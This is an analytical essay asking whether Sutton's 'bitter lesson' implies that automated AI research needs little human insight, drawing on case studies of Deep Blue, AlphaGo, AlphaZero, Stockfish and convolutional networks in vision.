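# The bitter lesson as an argument that AI progress needs little human insight

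## From Sutton's essay to a claim about automated research

The bitter lesson is a thesis about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in a short essay in March 2019. Sutton argued that general methods that can use growing amounts of computation have eventually outperformed methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. The phrase has since become a common reference point in the industry. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, the investor Sonya Huang tells Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

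Some people also read the essay as a forecast. They argue that if computation beat human expertise in chess, speech recognition and computer vision, it should do the same in AI research, and AI systems that run their own experiments should need few ideas from people. Others answer that it took insight to find each general method before anyone could scale it.

Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The professional computing society ACM (2025) gave him and Andrew Barto the 2024 Turing Award for this work, which began in the 1980s. He is not a neutral historian, because he has spent his career on learning, one of the two approaches that succeed in his account.

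### What Sutton argued in 2019

The argument depends mainly on two terms, computation and built-in knowledge. Computation, or compute, is the arithmetic a method performs. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Built-in knowledge, or a prior, is anything about a domain that designers fix in advance instead of having the system learn it. Examples include a chess program's table of piece values and a speech recogniser's model of the human vocal tract.

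Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He says most researchers work as if the available computation were constant, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton grants that a team could in principle pursue both approaches, but he thinks teams seldom manage to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and people grow attached to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

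He supports this with examples from the history of AI. In chess, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In computer vision, researchers at first wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks keep little of that beyond convolution (a small filter slid across the whole image) and a few related assumptions.

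Speech recognition is the most instructive example for what comes later. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing sounds with some probability, and estimate those probabilities from recordings. The statistical entrants did far more computation, and they won. Decades later, deep learning overtook hidden Markov models, using even less built-in knowledge and more computation and data.

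Sutton draws four observations from these histories. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, it plateaus and even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

Search means generating candidates, testing them and keeping the best, as a chess program does when it plays out possible lines of moves. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers, using data or experience, to reduce its errors or increase its rewards. Search can use more computation by examining more candidates, and learning can use more by training a bigger system for longer. Sutton recalls in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, that researchers once called such techniques "weak methods" because they used only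 general principles and lacked the power that supposedly came from human knowledge.

Sutton's closing advice goes beyond his account of AI's history. He argues that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and symmetry, are endlessly complex. He wants designers to stop trying to write them down and to build in only "meta-methods", his word for methods that find knowledge.

### Two readings, and the author's own

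The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with the essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. Part of the disagreement since then comes from people arguing over different claims. Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), separates a soft reading, that methods using computation have historically beaten hand-built knowledge, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes the hard reading as a popular belief that grew out of the essay, whether through Sutton's wording or his readers' interpretation. It argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient, both to explain recent progress and to guide the next steps.

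Sutton sides with the soft reading. In 2026 he posted a 26-word restatement of the lesson, which he summarizes in the Sequoia interview as advice not to be distracted by human knowledge and to concentrate on methods, like search and learning, that scale with computation. He then adds, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." He also repeats his 2019 concession that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, though their advocates have usually acted as if they did.

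Sutton's latest career move is further evidence that he does not support the hard reading of his essay. In July 2026 he left the start-up Keen Technologies to found his own laboratory, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) quotes his reason: present deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

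### The inference, step by step

The claim about automated research takes the soft reading and applies it to AI research itself. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. In the long run, general methods that use growing computation beat hand-built knowledge of a domain.
2. AI research is itself a domain. The hand-built knowledge in it is researchers' judgement about which designs to try and which experiments to run.
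3. Research agents, meaning AI systems that propose, code and run experiments by themselves, turn computation into search over that domain.
4. So scaled search by research agents will in the long run beat researchers' own judgement, and AI progress will need little human insight.

The first premise is a general rule inferred from the historical record, and Sutton does not vouch for it. In September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once there were millions of AI researchers. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that what held for those seventy years need not hold for the next seventy.

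Patel's question also contains an argument against the inference. On his reading, hand-crafting lost in the past because skilled human labour grows slowly while computation grows exponentially. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, the supply of skilled labour grows as fast as the supply of computation, and the economic reason for avoiding hand-crafted solutions weakens. A million automated researchers might then do best by writing specialised knowledge into every system they work on. Sutton did not accept this, pointing out that the Go program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. He asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. Both men could be right about different tasks, but the exchange does establish that automated research could scale even if general methods don't win.

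Some of Sutton's own text supports the second premise. He wants good approximations to the world's complexity to be found "by our methods, not by us", and he asks for agents "that can discover like we can". If discovery in general should be left to methods, it is hard to see why discoveries about AI should be an exception.

The rules of chess, however, fix both the search space, which is the set of candidates a search can try, and the evaluator, which is the test of which candidate is better. In AI research, somebody has to decide what counts as a candidate design and what score it should aim for. Each trial can also take far more computation. The 1997 chess machine examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, whereas a fair trial of a new way to train a large model requires a training run, which may take weeks and a sizeable share of a laboratory's computers. Search over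 research ideas therefore uses up the computation whose abundance is supposed to make search win.

Sutton also never explains how anyone finds a good meta-method, though he says designers should build meta-methods in. In his account of speech recognition, the old approach became a waste of time once computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use", but he does not say how somebody found that means. A defender of the inference can reply that a search could produce the meta-method, but then somebody has to choose the method for that search, and the same problem recurs at each higher level. The regress is harmless if nearly any general method succeeds with enough computation, because the choice at the top then hardly matters. That choice matters a great deal if general methods differ by large factors in what they achieve with the same computation.

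Sutton's own proposal shows how much structure a meta-method can have. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) includes his summary of the design. Every component learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a fixed five-step progression. Each learned weight has its own step size (how far a single example can move it), which the system also learns. The researcher Jake Beck heard Sutton present the design and later said on the podcast TalkRL that he found it odd for Sutton to argue against building in structure and then prescribe so much of it. Beck would rather have the system learn the learning algorithms too.

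Sutton could answer that OaK contains nothing about chess, physics or any other part of the world, only a way to learn about whatever world the agent is in. That answer would clear him of inconsistency, but he would also be conceding that knowledge of how to learn is knowledge, and that here it came from decades of one person's thinking. That thinking is still unfinished. Hu Hanyan (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reported from a conference in July 2026 that Sutton admitted nobody can implement OaK straight away.

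Sutton gives researchers even more credit for present systems. When Patel asked what makes today's models generalise, or apply what they have learned to new cases, Sutton answered, "The researchers did it." He argued that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems it has seen but does not favour one that generalises well. People try one arrangement after another until they find one that does. Patel doubted this, citing the widening range of mathematics and programming that language models handle, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

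### Choosing a method before it has won

All the winning methods Sutton named had already succeeded when he wrote about them. Someone deciding what to build next needs a way to tell beforehand which methods will succeed, and the lack of one is the selection problem.

In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen says the difficulty is the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, without claiming any evidence, that the approach behind AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if anyone had tried it on the computers of 1997. If he is right, the more general method was better in the long run but would have been a poor choice for winning tournaments for about two decades.

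A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Suppose a hand-built system has reached its plateau, and a general method would need an amount of computation C₁ to match it, when a research budget buys only C₀. If the computation that a fixed budget buys grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

t = log(C₁/C₀) / log g

years. With a thousandfold gap and a doubling every two years, t comes to about twenty years. The soft reading implies that t is finite. It gives no value for C₁, and without one nobody can tell whether to wait.

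Sometimes C₁ is enormous. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of simulating the forces between particles on a grid. Cranmer reports that traditional deep learning is nearly hopeless there but works once researchers build the symmetries of the physics into the network. Without those symmetries, the network seems to need much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. If the need grows exponentially with the size of the problem, then t grows in proportion to the size, and however cheap chips become, larger problems will remain out of reach without the built-in symmetries. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to put into mathematics. The inference to automated research would then depend largely on whether knowledge about AI research is weak in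 this sense, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

The formula covers a contest between a general method and a hand-built one. The essay offers even less help in choosing between two general methods, and some general methods have absorbed computation and still lost. Hidden Markov models, for example, were statistical, learned from data, and had just beaten the experts' rules. Someone reading Sutton's essay in 1980 would have had every reason to favor them. Sutton sees their later defeat as a further step in the same direction, and he is right, but nobody could have taken that step by applying the rule "prefer the general method" to the methods then in use.

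Multilayer perceptrons on images are another example. In these simplest of neural networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, with no assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They are therefore more general than convolutional networks, and they can readily use extra computation. Nielsen mentions an attempt to use them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but he considers such papers fun and closer to stunts than to the state of the art. He calls himself an outsider to the field and his notes are rough, so this is modest evidence that a more general method need not perform better with the computation people have.

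The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical learner known since the 1960s and more general than any that engineers have built. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight, and predicts by weighted vote. On any sequence, however long, its total error in bits exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of the shortest program that implements that predictor. No procedure can compute Solomonoff induction itself. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend it as the formal optimum in the limit of infinite computation and see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. They also stress that the constant becomes large against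 specialised methods that exploit background information, and that every predictive method starts with a bias that the data did not supply.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is less confident that the theory explains why neural networks work, and treats the discovery that they are biased towards simplicity as only a starting point. But both works agree that a learner must favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. Maximum generality is therefore no guide to choosing a method, because the most general method cannot be run and every less general one depends on a guess about what the world is like.

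Laboratories can partly remedy this by training several candidates at small scale, plotting how each improves with computation, and extrapolating. An automated system can run this test, and the test is valid when the ranking at small scale holds at large scale. If the ranking changes with scale, a search limited to small trials will pick the wrong candidate. Either way, the test only ranks candidates that a person or a system has already proposed.

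### Clark's case that research is mostly assembly

*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is the fullest recent argument that AI progress needs little human insight. Clark argues more from how AI researchers spend their time than from the history of AI methods. He thinks their work is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. In his description, researchers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it such as the data or the computation, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale again. Much of their other work is running known experiments with different settings. He considers paradigm-shifting ideas rare and gives two examples, the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of a network for each input.

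He then lists the parts of the loop that AI systems already perform. In one benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, their success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training code of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Agents did less well when they had to train a raw model further to improve its scores on a set of tests. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, while the versions produced by human teams scored 51%.

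Clark's description of the work is persuasive, and few people in the field would deny that most of it is debugging. But it covers how researchers divide their time, and the inference depends on how much each kind of work contributes to progress. He quotes Edison's line about one per cent inspiration. If that one per cent includes the transformer, it could account for far more than one per cent of the gain, and Clark himself says that such ideas can make AI dramatically more efficient with its resources. One can check this by measuring how much computation a new method saves at equal performance, a factor researchers call its compute-equivalent gain, and comparing that with the gain from all the tuning around it.

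Clark's evidence also tends to come from tasks where people have already set the goal and decided how to score the results. He notes that a program can easily check the answer in one of his examples, writing the low-level code that maps a model's arithmetic onto chips. Agents that excel at such tasks have shown that they can search well for solutions to problems that people have defined.

He concedes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but says it may not need to, since uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly. The evidence of creativity he cites is slight. A team of mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 of Paul Erdős's open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting. His concession describes AI in the spring of 2026 and may no longer hold, because AI systems have gone much further in mathematics in the months since.

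Clark puts the chance that a frontier model will autonomously train its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027. He gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks AI research contains "some requirement for creativity and heterodox insights". If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current paradigm has a fundamental deficiency and that further progress will require human invention.

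### Whether progress needs insight, and whose

Clark's last sentence combines two questions that have different answers and call for different evidence. The first is whether AI progress depends at all on conceptual discoveries, meaning new choices of what to compute, learn or optimise rather than better settings within a known family of methods. The second is whether a person has to make those discoveries.

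Sutton and Javed answer yes to the first question and no to the second. In the Sequoia interview, Javed says that people who shift a paradigm build new abstractions from their experience and plan with them, and that this skill is "totally missing in our current systems". He expects future agents to have it and to use it without human help. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton objects that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces, which rules out real discovery. He makes an exception for games and mathematics, where the rules are known and a system can plan with them. A research agent with a trustworthy external score is in a similar position, so the objection is strongest where nobody has yet worked out what to measure.

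The history of AI can help answer the first question, how far computation could have substituted for new ideas. For a past advance, one can estimate how much more computation the old method would have needed to match the new one. The same history provides almost no evidence on the second question, whether machines can make conceptual discoveries themselves. People made every such discovery in the record, but until very recently only people did AI research, so this is no evidence that machines cannot. Evidence would have to come from research agents working on problems where the better method was not already among the options their designers gave them.

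A search might also make a conceptual discovery without anything that deserves to be called insight, by trying enough variations and keeping those that score well. Sutton would count that as discovery, since variation, evaluation and selection are functions he wants agents to perform for themselves. For this to work, the search space has to contain the new idea, and the evaluator has to identify it within the number of trials the search can run. Where people have arranged both, they have set up the search rather than found the answer, and the size of their contribution depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the setup.

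## Chess and Go: what was removed and what people still designed

The rules of chess and Go provide much of the setup for a search. The engineers who built the winning programs also published enough detail to show how much human knowledge each program contained.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, chose its moves by tree search. It looked at each move it could make, each possible reply and so on, then scored the positions at the end of these lines. From those scores it worked backwards to a move, assuming that each player would always pick the move that scored best for them. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that could not affect the choice, and it followed some promising lines much deeper than the rest. The search could still rarely reach the end of the game, so Deep Blue's play depended heavily on how well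 it scored unfinished positions.

That scoring contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the project as a student in 1985, recalled in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that he first wanted to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. He came to doubt that speed was enough. In his slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he explains that his team's 1988 machine, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in long matches, where human opponents learn and exploit a computer's weaknesses. He therefore treated chip speed as secondary for Deep Blue. He wanted the chip to hold every evaluation term from the chess books, extra terms for every known weakness of computers, and connections for adding more later.

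Deep Blue's evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, according to Nielsen. One gave a rook blocked by a pawn about half the credit it would get on an open file if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. That feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Many others came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

Even the computation was specific to chess. Deep Blue ran on 480 custom chips, each with 64 cells, one per square, wired together according to how the pieces move. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need 25 to 100 billion instructions a second to do the work of one chip, which processed 2.5 million positions a second. That is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. The work consisted of generating moves, steering the search and applying chess knowledge.

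Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit Deep Blue's victory to several factors, including the chip, the parallel search, the evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, but they do not say how much each contributed. Deep Blue shows how far fast search could go when combined with expert knowledge, but it can't show that the knowledge was unnecessary, because nobody had removed it.

### AlphaGo and its human teachers

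This recipe was harder to apply to Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. Scoring unfinished positions was an even bigger obstacle. According to the book *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. So there was no good hand-written evaluation function for learning to replace in Go.

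DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks to choose moves and judge positions in its Go program AlphaGo. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 160,000 games on an online server. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a value network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a position. During play, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, with the human-trained policy network guiding which moves to explore. It judged positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

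People also built Go knowledge into the networks' input. Each position was encoded as 48 grids of numbers, which showed the stones on the board and hand-made features such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed. Silver and colleagues tested a version of the policy network that received only 12 of these grids, showing the stones and how recently each had been played. When both versions used AlphaGo's search, the 12-grid version won 34% of its games against the full one.

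Game programmers usually express such results on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A result of 34% corresponds to a deficit of about 115 points, which is a fair estimate of how much the hand-made features added to playing strength at the time.

Training on human games helped AlphaGo's search in a way that self-play did not yet match. Without search, the policy network improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the one trained to imitate people. But AlphaGo played better when its search used the network that imitated people. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This fits Sutton's observation that human knowledge helps in the short term.

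### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. Its only inputs were the stones in the current and recent positions and whose turn it was. The designers also merged the policy and value networks into one and dropped the quick simulated games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while the older program used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

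| Program | Human games in training | Hand-made Go features | Elo rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4,858 | 60–0 against top professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | No | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

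The AlphaGo Master row is the most informative because that program had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but kept the hand-made features and quick simulated games, and began its training with human games. It rates 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero rates another 327 above that. So Master made about three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee while still using human knowledge. This split is rough because the programs also trained for different lengths of time, but it suggests that the new network design and learning algorithm mattered more than removing human knowledge.

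The removal did no harm, though, and a second experiment suggests why. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and always predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variations.

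### How the training loop works

The new method was a training loop with tree search inside it.

1. The network takes a position *s* and returns **p**, a probability for every move, and *v*, an estimate of the result for the player to move. Its weights, written θ, start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one descends through the moves already explored, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beneath that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the network's suggestions and shifts towards moves that turn out well. At each new position, the network supplies fresh values of **p** and *v*, and the program updates the averages along the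 path.
3. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from these.
4. When the game ends, the rules supply the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program stores *s*, **π** and *z* for every position in the game.
5. Gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce the loss

   l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

6. At regular intervals the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

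The first term of the loss penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities **p** match the search's probabilities **π**. The third discourages large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly.

The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network guiding it would choose alone. The finished program was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. The network therefore has a stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger too.

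Most parts of AlphaGo Zero's training loop were old. The loop alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it, a classic procedure called policy iteration. Earlier Go programs had also learned from self-play, but reached only a weak amateur level. Other researchers had trained a network on the results of tree search for Atari games, but had not fed the improved network back into the search. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber used a similar loop for the board game Hex at about the same time as AlphaGo Zero. The loop was a conceptual discovery by the definition used here, because it was a new choice of what the network should learn from, but more than one group could reach it by combining known parts.

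### What the network design was worth

Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of the network's design separately from that of the learning algorithm. They trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games with the same loss. Two were plain convolutional networks, as in AlphaGo Lee, and two were residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry information past some layers. Each type had one version with separate policy and value networks and one that combined them. The researchers then gave all four versions AlphaGo Zero's search and had them play each other.

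Switching to a residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points above its opponent should win about 97% of their games.

In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a Computer-go mailing list discussion, Gian-Carlo Pascutto thought these gains very high compared with earlier experiments that members had reported, and attributed them to training the two outputs together. The games also came from a combined residual network, which may have favoured that design. Still, these are large effects for changes that contain no knowledge of Go. People originally devised residual networks for image recognition.

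The first AlphaGo gives some idea of how much hardware a similar gain would require. Running it on many machines instead of one raised the number of graphics processors from 8 to 176 and its rating from 2,890 to 3,140, a gain of 250 points for 22 times the processors. If returns continued at that rate, a gain of 600 points would take well over a thousand times as many. This extrapolation covers computation during play in an older program, not extra training, but it does show that more hardware was not an easy substitute for a better network.

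### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They removed several things that had suited Go or needed tuning. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight equivalent training examples, but AlphaZero did not. They also dropped the 55% test between old and new networks and used almost the same settings for all three games.

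For chess, AlphaZero generated 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. In a later match of 1,000 games, reported in Boing Boing's *Neural-net powered AI "crushes" top chess engine* (2018), it won 155 and lost 6. The longer match is better evidence, and it implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, compared with about 100 in the first match. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero had trained on more than four times as many games, which may have made up for not using the board's symmetry.

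Stockfish then had hand-made terms for pawn structure, king safety and much else, a carefully tuned book of openings and a table of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero used none of these. People still gave it the rules, an input shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on game length. They also encoded chess moves as a grid, but when they replaced the grid with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the result almost identical.

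The choice of search mattered more. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those that used alpha-beta. Programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta had also failed to compete with those that used faster, hand-written evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo search works better with a neural network because it averages over many estimates, so errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta passes the largest errors up the tree. AlphaZero, which used Monte Carlo search, beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Search and learning were both general methods, but people had to find a way to combine them that worked.

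These results are about as strong as evidence for the bitter lesson gets. Centuries of chess and Go knowledge proved unnecessary, and one algorithm mastered three games without anyone having to think hard about each one. An insight that works in many domains also takes little human effort per domain, so a defender of the bitter lesson can accept that people invented the training loop and still argue that progress after it needed mainly computation.

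AlphaZero gives less support to the claim about automated research. It searched over moves and network weights. Its search space did not include residual connections, alternative loss functions or other ways to combine search with learning, so no amount of self-play could have led it to the training loop, which people had to find. A research agent might find the next one, but AlphaZero's success is not evidence for that, because its designers did not build it to search for training methods.

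### The Stockfish objection

Stockfish has become the standard counterexample to the lesson. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes how its developers borrowed deep-learning techniques from Leela, a program that had learned chess by playing itself, given only the rules. They trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and put it inside their own highly engineered search. The new Stockfish beat Leela, has led the field since 2020, and can run on a phone. The essay concludes that a small special-purpose model inside human-designed software did better than a general method with more computation.

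The obvious reply is that Stockfish's developers did what Sutton would have told them to do when they replaced a handwritten evaluation with a learned one. They kept search, the other method he recommends, and a small network let that search examine far more positions. On this view, Stockfish still relies on computation but uses more of it to look ahead and less to judge each position.

That reply is right about the evaluation function but understates the chess knowledge in the search. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played decided which lines to deepen or cut partly by rules about checks, captures and the value of pieces. If the essay is right that this engineered search let the small network win, some built-in knowledge was still helping more than two decades after Deep Blue. Stockfish therefore counts against the strong claim that hand-built knowledge always becomes a handicap,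 but it supports the weaker claim that learning tends to replace such knowledge one part at a time.

### Why games favour the lesson

Games suit methods that rely on computation unusually well, partly because a program can generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero's first run produced about 68,000 games an hour, so it took less than two and a half hours to produce as many games as the 160,000 human ones used to train AlphaGo's policy network. Generating these games required computation but no human effort, whereas the text used to train a language model comes largely from people.

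The evaluator is also exact. The result *z* in the loss function comes straight from the rules, and a program can raise its score only by winning. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that it doesn't matter if a program wins at chess with an odd trick, because the rules have no loopholes, but most organisations have trouble even stating what they want.

Finally, AlphaGo Zero's search follows the same rules as the real game, so it never wrongly predicts the immediate result of a move. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

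## Image recognition: convolution built in, then relaxed

Image recognition has no rules that let a program generate its own training data or check its own answers. People have to take the photographs and usually have to decide whether a label such as "cat" is correct. Vision is therefore a harder test of the bitter lesson than chess or Go. Researchers have also removed one well-defined piece of built-in knowledge from vision systems and measured how much more data and computation the systems then needed.

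### From hand-made features to learned filters

The early vision programs in Sutton's history found edges by looking for sharp changes in brightness. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a later hand-designed method, picks out distinctive points in a picture and describes the brightness pattern around each one, so that a program can find the same point in another picture at a different size or angle. Sutton counts both among the methods the field has discarded.

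A convolutional network detects patterns with filters, and it learns all their weights by gradient descent. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 pixels by 3. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the results, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies further filters to these maps, so later layers can respond to larger patterns such as an eye or a wheel.

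LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used such a network to read digits from US zip codes. Its error rate was 1% when it could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. They did little preprocessing of the images, but they describe the architecture as "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". They wanted the network to have as few free weights to learn as possible without becoming too weak, and they accepted that designing the constraints took human effort.

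The wider field adopted convolutional networks after one of them, AlexNet, beat all earlier methods in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers stopped building in their knowledge of edges and corners, but they kept more abstract knowledge about images in the form of convolution.

### What convolution assumes and what it saves

Convolution assumes locality, meaning that nearby pixels are related, so a filter only needs to cover a small neighbourhood. It also assumes that an object may appear anywhere in the image, so the same weights should work at every position. If a cat moves 50 pixels to the right, the filters' responses to it shift by the same amount.

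A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, leaving out one constant per filter. Each filter produces a 224 × 224 map, so the layer outputs 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 numbers. A fully connected layer, as in a multilayer perceptron, would need a weight from every input to every output, or about 483 billion weights, to produce an output of the same size.

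| Layer producing 64 maps from a 224 × 224 colour image | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 483 billion | 483 billion |
| Local 3 × 3 filters, with separate weights at each position | 87 million | 87 million |
| Convolution (local filters, same weights everywhere) | 1,728 | 87 million |

Locality cuts both the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic by a factor of about 5,600. Sharing the weights cuts their number by another factor of 50,000 but saves no arithmetic, because the layer still has to apply them at every position. Sharing also reduces the amount of data needed for training, because a filter can learn from about 50,000 positions in each image, whereas separate weights would each learn from one.

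### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Brooks's first example in *A Better Lesson* (March 2019) was convolution. Image labelling was one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, and people had designed the convolutional front end of its networks to handle objects anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would be pedantic and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

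He then argued that the human work had moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks lacked colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light, and he blamed this for a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A bigger training set might be the remedy, but people would have to assemble it and express what they wanted through the labels. He considered this just as much a way of building in knowledge. People also had to design a suitable architecture and training procedure for most problems.

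Brooks's remaining objections concerned the resources that learning requires. Networks need huge datasets to learn what people can learn from a handful of examples, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Chips were improving more slowly than before, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Engineers were designing special chips to save power, but this took more human analysis and tied the hardware to particular networks. Brooks concluded that we have to count everything a solution requires, and that every solution so far had needed substantial human ingenuity.

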